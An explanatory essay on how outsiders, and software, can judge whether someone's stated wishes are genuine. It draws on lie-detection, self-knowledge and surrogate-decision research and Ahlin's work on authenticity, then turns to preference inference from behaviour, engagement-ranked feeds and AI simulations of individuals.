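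Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths as they heard them, without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when tossing a coin would have made them right 50% of the time. They recognized 47% of the lies, but also took 39% of the true statements for lies. So if the friend thinks there is an even chance that Daniel is lying, and then finds his manner dishonest, the probability should rise only to

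0.47 / (0.47 + 0.39) ≈ 0.55

In a later analysis, Bond and DePaulo found little sign that some people are much better than others at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual score was about 75%, no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

These people were at least trying to catch speakers who knew the truth. If Daniel believes what he says, he has no lie to give away, as Trivers pointed out. *This Examined Life* (Tenney, Vazire and Mehl, 2013) describes studies in which observers thought overconfident people were more capable than people who judged themselves accurately. The overconfident people were calm and relaxed, spoke in a factual tone, and avoided boasts that others could easily check.

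Knowing someone for a few weeks may not help much in judging whether they are honest with themselves. Shakti Lamba and Vivek Nityananda asked students in newly formed tutorial groups to predict their own marks and one another's. Peers tended to predict marks that were too high for students who overrated themselves and too low for those who underrated themselves. The pattern was still there six weeks later.

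Observers judge better once they have a record to compare with the person's claims. In another set of studies that Tenney and colleagues describe, confident job applicants did well at first but did worse when it emerged that they had overrated their abilities, while applicants who had been accurate about their strengths and weaknesses did not. Daniel's friend should pay less attention to how sincere he sounds and more to whether his account fits what happened.

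Liars tend to give fewer details than honest people and to contradict themselves more. Detail is less useful for judging whether Daniel is deceiving himself, because he spent whole days that winter planning his own farm and could describe it down to the hinges either way. A contradiction may be more useful to the friend, for example if Daniel says in April that he loved the mornings but wrote in a January message that he couldn't face another one.

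### What friends see better than the person does

Most people assume they know themselves better than anyone else does. Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, asked 61 people how accurately people can judge their own everyday behaviour and that of others they know well. The participants thought people judge themselves more accurately on all of the 25 behaviours except laughing.

Vazire and Mehl then tested this assumption on 80 students. The students rated how much they did various things compared with the average person, and friends, parents and partners rated them too. For four days, each student wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. Across 20 behaviours, the students' own ratings had an average correlation of 0.26 with the recordings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. The combined ratings of the people close to them also averaged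 0.26, and those of a single friend averaged 0.23. Neither the students nor the people close to them were very accurate, although four days of recordings may not show how some students usually behave.

In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010), Vazire proposed that accuracy depends on two features of a trait. One is how easily others can observe it. The other is how desirable or undesirable it is, because people find it hard to be objective about traits that matter to their self-image. To test this, 165 volunteers rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers rated them as well. Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tasks that served as a check on the ratings. The volunteers took an intelligence test, joined a group discussion with no leader, and gave a two-minute speech to a stern experimenter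 about what they liked and disliked about their bodies. These were the results for volunteers and friends:

| Kind of trait | Examples | Who was more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to observe | Anxiety, self-esteem | The person |
| Easy to observe | Talkativeness, assertiveness | Neither |
| Very desirable | Intelligence, creativity | Friends |

In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire reports that friends and relatives consistently rated people more favorably than people rated themselves, but were better at telling who had more of a trait and who had less. Suppose three people deserve 4, 5 and 6 out of 10 for patience. Their friends give them 7, 8 and 9, and they give themselves 6, 4 and 5. Each friend's rating is three points too high, but the friends' ratings put the three people in the right order and the self-ratings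 do not.

Daniel's friend therefore shouldn't assume that Daniel thinks too well of himself. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, which combined 152 samples totaling 33,033 people, found almost no average difference between how people rated their own personalities and how others rated them. Some people think too well of themselves and others too badly, so the friend has to find out which is true of Daniel.

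Later tests have only partly supported Vazire's proposal. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) compared 448 Austrian pupils' scores on ability tests with ratings by the pupils and their classmates. Among 14-year-olds, only classmates could judge verbal intelligence, and only the pupils could judge how well they managed emotions. But pupils and classmates could both judge creativity, which Vazire's volunteers had judged poorly in themselves. *Extending the self-other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model* (2023) applied the proposal to personality disorders, where its predictions were right in 10 of 18 analyses.

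Other people's views of someone can also predict how that person's life will go. Luan, Poorthuis and colleagues (2019), in *Unique predictive power of other‐rated personality*, followed 186 German adolescents to the age of 29. Adding personality ratings by parents and friends at 12, and by parents at 17, to the adolescents' own ratings improved predictions of outcomes such as education, income and relationships. This was so even though the participants reported the outcomes themselves, which should have favoured their own ratings.

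None of these studies covered wants, so applying them to Daniel takes some guesswork. Vazire thinks people typically know their own hopes, fears and preferences better than anyone else does, though they sometimes get them wrong. If so, Daniel is probably the better judge of whether the thought of a farm appeals to him, while his friend may be better at judging whether he is patient, works hard and finishes what he starts. Daniel's honesty with himself is harder for both of them to judge. Daniel may misjudge it because it is a flattering trait, and much of it goes on in his head, where his friend can't see it.

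Closeness helps with some of this. *An other perspective on personality*, which combined many earlier studies, found that seeing a person often makes observers somewhat more accurate, but that large gains require intimacy. Intimacy helped most with traits that are hard to see and very little with desirable ones such as agreeableness. *Knowing yourself and your partner* (Bühler, Scheling and Wrzus, 2025) studied 292 people who had recently moved in with a partner. Those who were more satisfied with the relationship judged their partners no more accurately, but people were more accurate when the couple were alone together than when others were present.

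### Predicting what a relative would choose

Doctors often ask relatives what an unconscious patient would want, so researchers have tested how well relatives can answer. In the usual study, patients who can still make decisions say which treatments they would accept in imagined situations, such as a severe stroke, and a relative separately predicts their answers. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other representatives were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role, or when the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

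The people predicting a patient's choices had often known the patient for decades, but they still got about one answer in three wrong. Most of the choices were whether to accept or refuse a treatment, so guessing would also have produced many correct answers. Daniel's friend should be modest about predicting what Daniel would choose in a life neither of them has lived.

But the studies count the patient's own answer as correct. If a man says he would refuse a ventilator, and his wife predicts that he would accept one because she knows he talks bravely about death, the researchers mark her wrong, although she might be right about what he would do. The 68% figure therefore measures how well relatives predict what patients say, not how often they recognize a patient's self-deception.

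### How much a contradiction proves

Daniel says he wants to farm, but he has signed a two-year lease on his flat. How strongly this suggests that he is deceiving himself depends on how common such contradictions are among people who are honest with themselves.

Nobody has measured this, so the following figures are invented. Say that 20% of people who report a wish like Daniel's are deceiving themselves. Say also that 60% of the self-deceived do something that contradicts their words, and so do 30% of the others. The others might have signed a lease because the landlord insisted, because they were short of money, or because they wanted a home to come back to if the farm failed. Out of 100 people like Daniel:

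- 20 are deceiving themselves, and 12 of these show a contradiction.
- 80 are not, and 24 of these show one too.

So 36 people show a contradiction, and the chance that any one of them is self-deceived is

12 / (12 + 24) = 1/3

The lease should make the friend more suspicious, but Daniel is still twice as likely to be honest with himself as to be deceiving himself. If he had shown no contradiction, the probability that he was deceiving himself would have fallen from 20% to 12.5%.

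A second contradiction of the same strength would raise the probability to one half, and a third contradiction would raise it to two-thirds, but only if the contradictions are independent. Besides signing the lease, Daniel has put his name down for next season's football. He may have done both because he expects to stay in the city for another year while he saves. If so, the friend is counting one piece of evidence twice.

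The starting figure matters just as much. A friend who assumes that half of all such wishes are self-deceived would reach two-thirds after seeing the lease alone. Two friends could therefore agree about everything Daniel has done and still disagree about whether he is deceiving himself, because one started out more cynical.

### Ahlin's argument against judging authenticity

The philosopher Jesper Ahlin thinks outsiders face a deeper problem when they judge whether a desire is a person's own. In *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* (2017), he imagines Anna, a young ballet dancer who loves dancing "more than anything else". She has injured her leg, and without minor surgery she risks an amputation that would end her career. She understands all this, is under no pressure, and has no mental disorder, but she refuses the surgery. Her doctor feels that this isn't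 the real Anna, and wonders whether that could be a reason to overrule her.

Under the usual rules of informed consent, it could not. A patient's decision counts if she has the relevant information, chooses voluntarily and is competent to decide. Ahlin asks whether doctors should add authenticity to the list, and argues that they should not:

1. To overrule a patient because her desire is inauthentic, doctors need a reliable way to tell that it is.
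2. On some theories, a desire is authentic if the person would approve of it on learning exactly why she has it. Doctors can't observe what Anna would think in a state of mind she has never been in. Even if she could enter it, they have no way to verify that she really approved.
3. On other theories, the desire must have come about in the right way. Doctors would have to trace its history, probably by analysing Anna in depth and interviewing people who knew her at the time. She would have to consent to that as well.
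4. On yet other theories, the desire must fit with her other desires. Doctors would need a complete list of those, including desires she would have in situations that haven't arisen yet.
5. So doctors have no reliable test, and consent should not depend on one.

Ahlin also objects that finding a clash between two desires doesn't show which of them is inauthentic. Of the objections to the theories in step 4, this seems to me the hardest to answer. If a woman surprises everyone who knows her by saying that she is gay, her desire doesn't fit the life she has led, but it would be absurd to conclude that the desire is therefore inauthentic. For all the doctor knows, Anna's devotion to ballet was never really hers. Ahlin concludes that the answer "cannot be discovered, but must be decided".

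Ahlin accepts that his three groups may not cover every theory, and that he leaves out theories on which some desires are inauthentic because of their content, such as a desire to submit completely to someone else. One could also object that he asks for more than many observers need, since an observer without a reliable test can still have evidence. A doctor needs something close to certainty to operate on Anna against her will, but a friend needs only a reason to wonder before asking her what has changed. Ahlin agrees that a surprising refusal can justify some response from the doctor, such as checking again that Anna understands her situation, explaining it differently, or having a colleague confirm the facts.

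The argument is also about authenticity, which may be a little harder to observe than honesty with oneself. Nobody can watch Anna approve of a desire, but others can sometimes see whether she opens her test results, returns a call or misremembers what she said last month.

### When a judgment might be justified

In *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* (2018), Ahlin later described a narrow set of cases in which observers may judge a desire inauthentic. He presumes that people's desires are authentic unless there is evidence that they are not. His central case is a 40-year-old man who developed a sexual interest in children because of a brain tumour. The interest disappeared when surgeons removed the tumour and returned when the tumour grew back.

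The man's desire had a cause foreign to his normal make-up, and it clashed seriously with the life he had built. Both facts count against the desire being his own, but Ahlin thinks neither is enough alone. A tumour might make someone who already loved sugar crave it, and a person might discover a surprising desire that had been there all along.

Even together, a foreign cause and out-of-character behaviour are not enough, as a case from the neurologist Oliver Sacks shows. A shy woman of about 90 began to flirt with young men, make jokes and enjoy herself. She correctly guessed that she had neurosyphilis, an old infection that had reached her brain. But she liked her new self and asked Sacks not to cure the infection, only to stop it getting worse.

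Ahlin therefore added the requirement that observers make the judgment only about people who want to live by prevailing social and moral standards, and only about desires that those standards seriously condemn. In a later article, *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy*, he instead required that the person have a medical condition that may lead people to hurt themselves or others. This seems better, because prevailing standards can be cruel. In a town that despised gay people, a gay man who wanted to fit in could have met the earlier requirement.

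Daniel doesn't qualify on either version. He has no illness that we know of, and few people would condemn a wish to keep goats. His friend may still think he is making a mistake, but would need a different argument.

### The charge that nobody can refute

Suppose the friend says, "You don't want a farm. You're deceiving yourself." Daniel says he isn't. The friend replies, "That's exactly what someone who was deceiving himself would say."

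The reply is true, but someone who wasn't deceiving himself would also deny the charge. Suppose 90% of self-deceived people would deny it, as would 95% of people wrongly accused. If the friend starts out thinking there is a one-third chance that Daniel is deceiving himself, Daniel's denial should lower that to about 32%. Anger wouldn't settle the matter either. The doctoral student who threw her sherry may have been deceiving herself, but people also lose their tempers when someone wrongly tells them what they think.

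Probability theory also limits what the friend can conclude. Before Daniel answers, the friend's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the friend would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. If a denial would raise the probability, an admission must lower it. So a friend who would become more confident after either answer is not learning anything from Daniel.

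Such a charge can still be true, but if it is false, Daniel can't show that it is, and the friend will never find out. Daniel may also give in and start supplying reasons why he never wanted a farm, since people often explain choices they never made. The friend would then take those reasons as confirmation.

To make the charge testable, the friend has to predict something that Daniel would probably do if he were deceiving himself and probably wouldn't do otherwise. The friend also has to make the prediction before finding out. Daniel has been putting off a call to the smallholder who gave up. The friend might say, "I think you're avoiding her, and if I'm right you won't have rung her by the end of the month." Suppose that 80% of self-deceived people in his position would fail to ring, compared with 20% of the others. Starting from one-third again, the probability of self-deception becomes:

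| What Daniel does | Probability that he is deceiving himself |
|---|---|
| He doesn't ring | 2/3 |
| He rings | 1/9 |

Now Daniel's behaviour can count in his favour. The test works less well if he rings only to win the argument, and better if he agreed beforehand that it was fair. It shows only whether he avoids unwelcome evidence. He could ring her, listen carefully and still be wrong about what he wants, or he could put off the call, as people put off calling the dentist, and still want the farm very much.

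### What observers bring to the judgment

Friends have values and interests of their own, which can influence their judgment. Experiments on the true self suggest that people tend to attribute to someone's true self whatever they themselves think is good. Ahlin likewise found it easy to call the man's desires inauthentic but hard to say the same of the old woman's, although an illness had caused both. Relatives rarely call a doctor when a gloomy person suddenly becomes cheerful, as they might when a cheerful person suddenly becomes gloomy.

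A friend may also want Daniel to be wrong. If he moves, the football team loses a player and the friend loses someone to see on Thursdays. The friend might remember every hobby Daniel has abandoned and forget that he has kept the same job for years. This would fit Mele's description of self-deception, except that the false belief would be about Daniel rather than the friend. A friend who envied Daniel or sold farm machinery would have a different bias.

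Asking several people can help, because their biases may partly cancel out. Luan and colleagues describe a study of longevity in which a single friend's ratings of someone's personality didn't predict how long the person lived, but the combined ratings of three to eight friends did. For some traits, the combined ratings predicted it better than the person's own. The friends need to judge separately. If they have all discussed Daniel in the pub, they may only be repeating whoever spoke first. Their biases are also less likely to cancel out if they all have the same interest in keeping him in the city.

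### When acting on a judgment becomes paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. The friend isn't being paternalistic by telling Daniel, "I don't think you enjoyed the winter." Declining to write his resignation letter isn't usually paternalistic either, because he can write it himself. But if the friend promises to post the letter and then hides it, or tells the bank that Daniel is unstable, the friend has taken the decision away from him.

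Ahlin insists that a finding of inauthenticity is not enough to justify interfering. The person who interferes must also be sufficiently certain, and the interference must be proportionate to what is at stake. The same should apply to self-deception. If the friend puts the probability of self-deception at one-third, there is a two-thirds chance that interfering would thwart someone who knows his own mind. Even if the friend is certain, competent adults are normally allowed to make bad decisions about their own lives, and many of those decisions probably involve some self-deception.

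Doctors rely on competence partly because they can test it. *Authenticity in Bioethics* (Ahlin Marceta, 2019), a thesis that Ahlin wrote under his later surname, describes a 15-to-20-minute interview in which patients explain the medical information in their own words, say how it applies to them, and give reasons for their choice. Some ethicists think doctors should demand stronger evidence of competence when a decision is riskier. Patients can fail this interview by having delusions about their illness, but it doesn't test whether they are being honest with themselves about what they want, and Daniel would surely pass a similar one about mortgages.

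A person can also give permission in advance. Some psychiatric patients sign what ethicists call a Ulysses contract, in which they ask staff to treat them during a future crisis even if they refuse at the time. Supporters say the contract expresses what the patient really wants. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects that it is difficult to know which of a patient's desires are authentic. The patient may have had good reasons to change their mind since signing.

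A weaker arrangement avoids most of this problem. Before leaving for the farm, Daniel could have asked his friend to keep the messages he sent that winter and show them to him before he bought anything. The friend would be doing what Daniel asked, and Daniel could still buy the farm after reading them.

### Judgments a friend can support

Some judgments about another person's honesty with themselves are reasonable. A friend can tell Daniel, "You have told me three times that you would ring her, and you haven't," because the friend has seen this and isn't claiming to know what Daniel wants deep down. "When you're unhappy at work, you tend to plan a new life, and you usually drop the plan when work improves" is a broader claim. A friend of fifteen years who has watched this happen four times could have good evidence for it, but someone who met Daniel last spring could not. Neither of them could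 know enough to tell him, "You don't really want a farm."

Even a well-supported judgment may have little effect at first. Vazire reports that small amounts of feedback do little to change how people see themselves. This may frustrate the friend, but it doesn't justify a stronger accusation. If Daniel still doesn't agree, that isn't evidence that he is avoiding the truth.

Daniel may also know something his friend doesn't. If the friend brings up the call, Daniel might say that he rang the woman in February, that she talked for an hour about her divorce, and that she had given up the farm because of the divorce, not the work. The friend can ask what else she said, and should then stop counting the call against him.

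## What a record of choices reveals about a person's wishes

For eight months, the company behind Daniel's video app has recorded which videos he watched, how long he stayed on each one and when he put the phone down, which is evidence his friend lacks. But nobody at the company has asked Daniel what he wants, so its software has to infer that from what he does.

Software that infers what people want from what they choose relies on revealed preference. People can easily say they want something, but they have a reason to choose carefully when they spend their own time or money. The method also suits software because people leave a record of their behaviour whenever they use it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that surveys of users produce far less data. Some AI researchers use the same idea in inverse reinforcement learning,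 in which a program observes someone's actions and infers which goals would explain them.

All of this assumes that people do what they want, or at least come close. Without that assumption, a record of someone's choices reveals little about their wishes.

### One record, four explanations

Suppose Daniel gets into bed at eleven every night and scrolls through videos until midnight. He might love scrolling, or he might want to sleep and lack the self-control to stop.

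Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of two things. A reward function, R, scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. A planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

p(R) = π

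This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. At least four combinations fit Daniel's nights:

| Daniel | What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Contented | Videos more than sleep | He does what he most wants. |
| Weak-willed | Sleep more than videos | He gives in to whatever tempts him at that moment. |
| Automatic | Nothing in particular | He scrolls at eleven, whatever he wants. |
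| Perverse | Sleep above everything, and he loathes videos | He always does what he least wants. |

The last two are absurd, but they fit the record as well as the others do. Any set of wants fits any behaviour, because we can always imagine a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the person wants.

Watching Daniel for longer won't help. Suppose the company's engineers start out thinking that he is twice as likely to be contented as weak-willed. Both explanations predict that he will scroll tonight, so after 240 nights the odds are

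(2/1) × (1/1)²⁴⁰ = 2/1

which is where they started. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about scientific theories. If two theories make identical predictions, their relative probability never changes, and for the purpose of prediction it doesn't matter which one we use. It matters a great deal to Daniel, though, because the contented man would like more videos and the weak-willed man would like the app to stop at eleven.

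The engineers could look for other evidence, such as whether Daniel has bought a gadget that locks his phone at night, which would seem to show that he wants to sleep. But he might have bought it on impulse after reading an alarming article about insomnia, and the scrolling might be his considered choice. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for such evidence by supposing that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. This observer would know that Daniel buys the lock and then switches it off, but couldn't tell from this which act was the lapse.

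When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate an explanation. The automatic Daniel is very simple by this measure, since his program only has to describe what he does. A realistic explanation needs a longer program, because it also has to specify how strong each of his weaknesses is, and perhaps why he can resist biscuits but not goats.

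Simplicity can't even distinguish wants from their opposites. Let −R be Daniel's wants with every score reversed, and let −p be a planner that treats each want as its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and the second explanation is longer than the first only by a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove, almost trivially, that any wants can fit any behaviour. They argue but don't prove that realistic explanations are longer than absurd ones when written as programs, and a program's length depends partly on the language it is written in. Their argument about opposites is harder to rebut. Reversing both a person's wants and the way they act on them predicts the same behaviour, and the program is barely longer, since any sensible programming language can express a minus sign briefly.

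### Assumptions that would settle it

Daniel's friends wouldn't take the perverse explanation seriously for a moment. People judge one another's wants and weaknesses all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they haven't learned from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they include a view about what it is reasonable to want or do. Different assumptions would give different answers about Daniel:

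- *People do what they want, apart from random slips.* Then Daniel is contented, since random slips wouldn't happen at eleven every night. Many programs that learn from behaviour assume something like this, and it misleads them when a person makes the same mistake repeatedly.
- *People give too much weight to whatever they can have immediately.* Then he could be weak-willed. If on Monday he sets the lock for Wednesday, and on Wednesday he switches it off, this assumption favours the choice he made on Monday.
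- *What people say they want, when calm, is evidence of what they want.* Then the company could ask him.

Each assumption is plausible but sometimes false. The third, for example, fails if Daniel is deceiving himself. However, a program that makes none of them cannot rule out the man who loathes videos.

Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and decides to call Bob's bet. She might want to win and have calculated that Bob's cards are probably worse. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. She makes the same call either way. If we could see how she decided, we could tell whether she used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would first have to know what the parts of her brain represented, which we can't observe directly.

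### When more use leaves the user worse off

A host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps may not know whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. Kleinberg and colleagues begin with a version of this example and model a user in the guest's position.

The user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each video, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next one with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the videos. (This p has nothing to do with the planner.) If the impulsive side doesn't act, the considered side decides whether to stay. After each video there is a probability q that the considered side still wants more. Until it has had enough, a video is worth v on average, and watching one always uses time that would be worth W elsewhere. On average, a session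 then has

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the part after that, when the user would like to leave but keeps watching.

Let v be 3, W be 1 and q be 0.8, so that Daniel wants five videos a night on average and gains 2 from each. Now suppose the engineers make the videos steadily more moreish and change nothing else:

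| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, opening the app would leave him worse off on average, so he stops opening it. The engineers would see him watch more after every change and then suddenly leave.

They couldn't have avoided this by studying the length of his sessions more closely. He might watch ten videos a night because the app now holds his considered interest for longer (q = 0.9 and p = 0), which gives him a benefit of 20, or because the videos are more moreish (q = 0.8 and p = 5/6), which gives him a benefit of 5. Sessions can also grow for reasons unrelated to impulse. Someone who wants to learn to trim a hoof might sit through six slow videos when one short one would have been better.

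Moreishness isn't always bad, because a gripping video may also be a good one. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to benefit its users but mistakes what they do for what they want. A company that profits from longer sessions would have a further reason to make the same mistake.

The model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that the considered side's preferences are the user's actual ones. Once the engineers accept this, they could learn a lot from one extra question. If Daniel says he meant to watch five videos and he watched ten, then p/(1 − p) is 5 and p is 5/6. This works only if he reports his intentions accurately. The company also shouldn't simply try to minimise unwanted viewing, since a person who never opens the app has none.

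### Feeds compared with what users say they want

The model shows that engagement can be a poor measure of benefit, but not how often it is. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared Twitter's feed with what its users said they wanted to see. Twitter chose tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. In the company's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with this feed than with one that showed the newest tweets first, so by the standard of revealed preference, they preferred it.

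In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-ranked feed would have shown each person, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

People rated tweets from the engagement-ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the newest-first feed, but they rated the engagement-ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. So the extra time people spent on the platform was a poor guide to how much they wanted to see what was on it, especially the political tweets.

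Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, mostly because the feed left out tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side and left hostility towards the other side about the same. People may want such a feed on reflection as well as on impulse. The ten tweets came from a pool of only about twenty, though, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. With a bigger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from their opponents. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

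A newer study suggests that some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of a person's wishes than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. They compared the values these users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts that the feed promoted from among these tended to go against their values (−0.15). When the study was repeated, this mismatch appeared again for Democrats, but Republicans showed a very slight match.

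People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to object. According to Epstein and colleagues, X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. They suspect that this weighting contributes to the mismatch, but haven't tested whether it does.

Following an account, liking a post and replying to one are all choices, so each could count as a revealed preference, but here they suggest different wishes. If Daniel writes "You'd never manage that in February" under a video about goats, the software could take his objection as a sign that he wants more goat videos.

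### The same question on different days

A person with no conflict between impulse and judgment may still choose differently from one day to the next. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with moral choices. Researchers often collect such choices once and then use them to train an AI system.

Participants read about pairs of imaginary kidney patients and decided which of the two should get the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, such as the patient's years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and drinking habits. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, about two days apart on average. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 people who gave valid responses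 in at least three sessions.

When people saw the same pair of options again, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They changed their answers more often when the choice was close by their own standards, and people who took more facts into account changed theirs more often in general. This suggests that not all the changes were careless.

The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Keswani and colleagues then divided people into four groups, by whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median:

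| Answers to repeated pairs | Model of how they decide | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They did the same, but started with a more complicated way of deciding. |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They used many facts throughout and changed little. |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They used many facts and kept changing how much each one counted. |

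AI models predicted choices less accurately for people who were unstable in both respects. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable in both respects. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors than the neural networks in every group. Predictions for the least stable people also tended to get worse as more time passed after the training session.

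Some of this error is unavoidable. If a woman chooses the same patient 80% of the time, and nothing distinguishes the other occasions, even someone who knows her habits perfectly will be wrong one time in five.

It is harder to tell why a person's choices have changed. Suppose a participant weighs six facts in the first session, but by the fourth looks only at how many years of life the transplant would add. She may have thought about it and concluded that nothing else should matter, or she may be tired of comparing kidney patients and have found a quick way to finish. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should learn from the change if it reflects her considered view and ignore it if it comes from fatigue. But her choices could be identical in both cases, so the system can't tell which it is from the choices alone.

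How long she takes to answer is also ambiguous evidence. Slower people in the study were slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choices harder. More sessions of the same kind would only show that she kept using her rule, which both explanations predict. To find out why she changed, somebody would have to ask her.

Her answer might not be accurate either. People who completed all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers gave ratings further from the weights the researchers had inferred from their choices, apparently because they said more facts had mattered than their choices showed. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the study used imaginary patients and lasted about two weeks, so real decisions over several years could look quite different.

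### Asking for reasons

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a method that asks people to explain their judgments and then gives them a chance to reconsider. In their first study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled character was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples among its neighbours' orchards. The method has five steps:

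1. The person looks at a few varied examples and says whether each is respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as whether the character stays on its own land, and suggests others they might consider.
3. The person says why those features do or don't matter, and can go back and revise their earlier answers.
4. The person then judges an example that the language model is especially unsure about.
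5. The language model uses the whole conversation to predict how the person would judge new examples.

In a second study, nine people used the same method to say what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid hurting somebody. Blair and colleagues compared the results with those from a similar method without the reflective conversation, and from a small neural network that learned from 30 of a person's judgments without explanations.

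| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 judgments | 59% | 79% |

For respectful behaviour, the scores give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would give about 50%. The reflective conversation helped in both studies, although the second result is shaky because that study had only nine people. It needed only four to six examples from each person. But for the car, plain choices did much better once there were 30 of them. Reasons seem most useful when there is little data and people differ a lot. People did differ in the first study, where only one pair of participants used the same set of features to judge respect. A network trained on everyone's combined judgments did no better than guessing.

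Several people's idea of respect changed during the conversation, sometimes because the language model had suggested something they hadn't considered. This could be helpful, as when a friend reminds Daniel about the vet's bills. But participants judged the test examples *after* the conversation, so a higher score could mean that the system had learned their view or that they had partly adopted the system's. The choice-blindness experiments make the second possibility hard to dismiss, since people readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current language models. Current models might be better both at drawing out someone's reasons and at planting new ones.

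### Simulating one person

With enough information about somebody, an AI model can try to answer questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues tried this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the latest version of a study that first appeared in 2024. Each participant talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and opinions, and filled in questionnaires. Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to imitate each person on 150 questions from a long-running national survey, without seeing the answers it had to predict. Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again.

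| Source of the prediction | Matches with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and questionnaires | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

An open-weight language model did slightly better, at 75.2%, after training on other participants' answers to the same questions.

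People often quote a figure of 85% from an earlier version of this work. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this didn't mean that the simulations gave the right answer 85% of the time. It meant that they were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating themselves. On the same basis, the 72.8% in the new version becomes 92%. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so this way of reporting the result flatters any method. It is more informative to ask how much the simulation adds to the most common answer, compared with what the person adds:

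(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) ≈ 0.67

So the best simulation from Claude covers about two-thirds of the distance.

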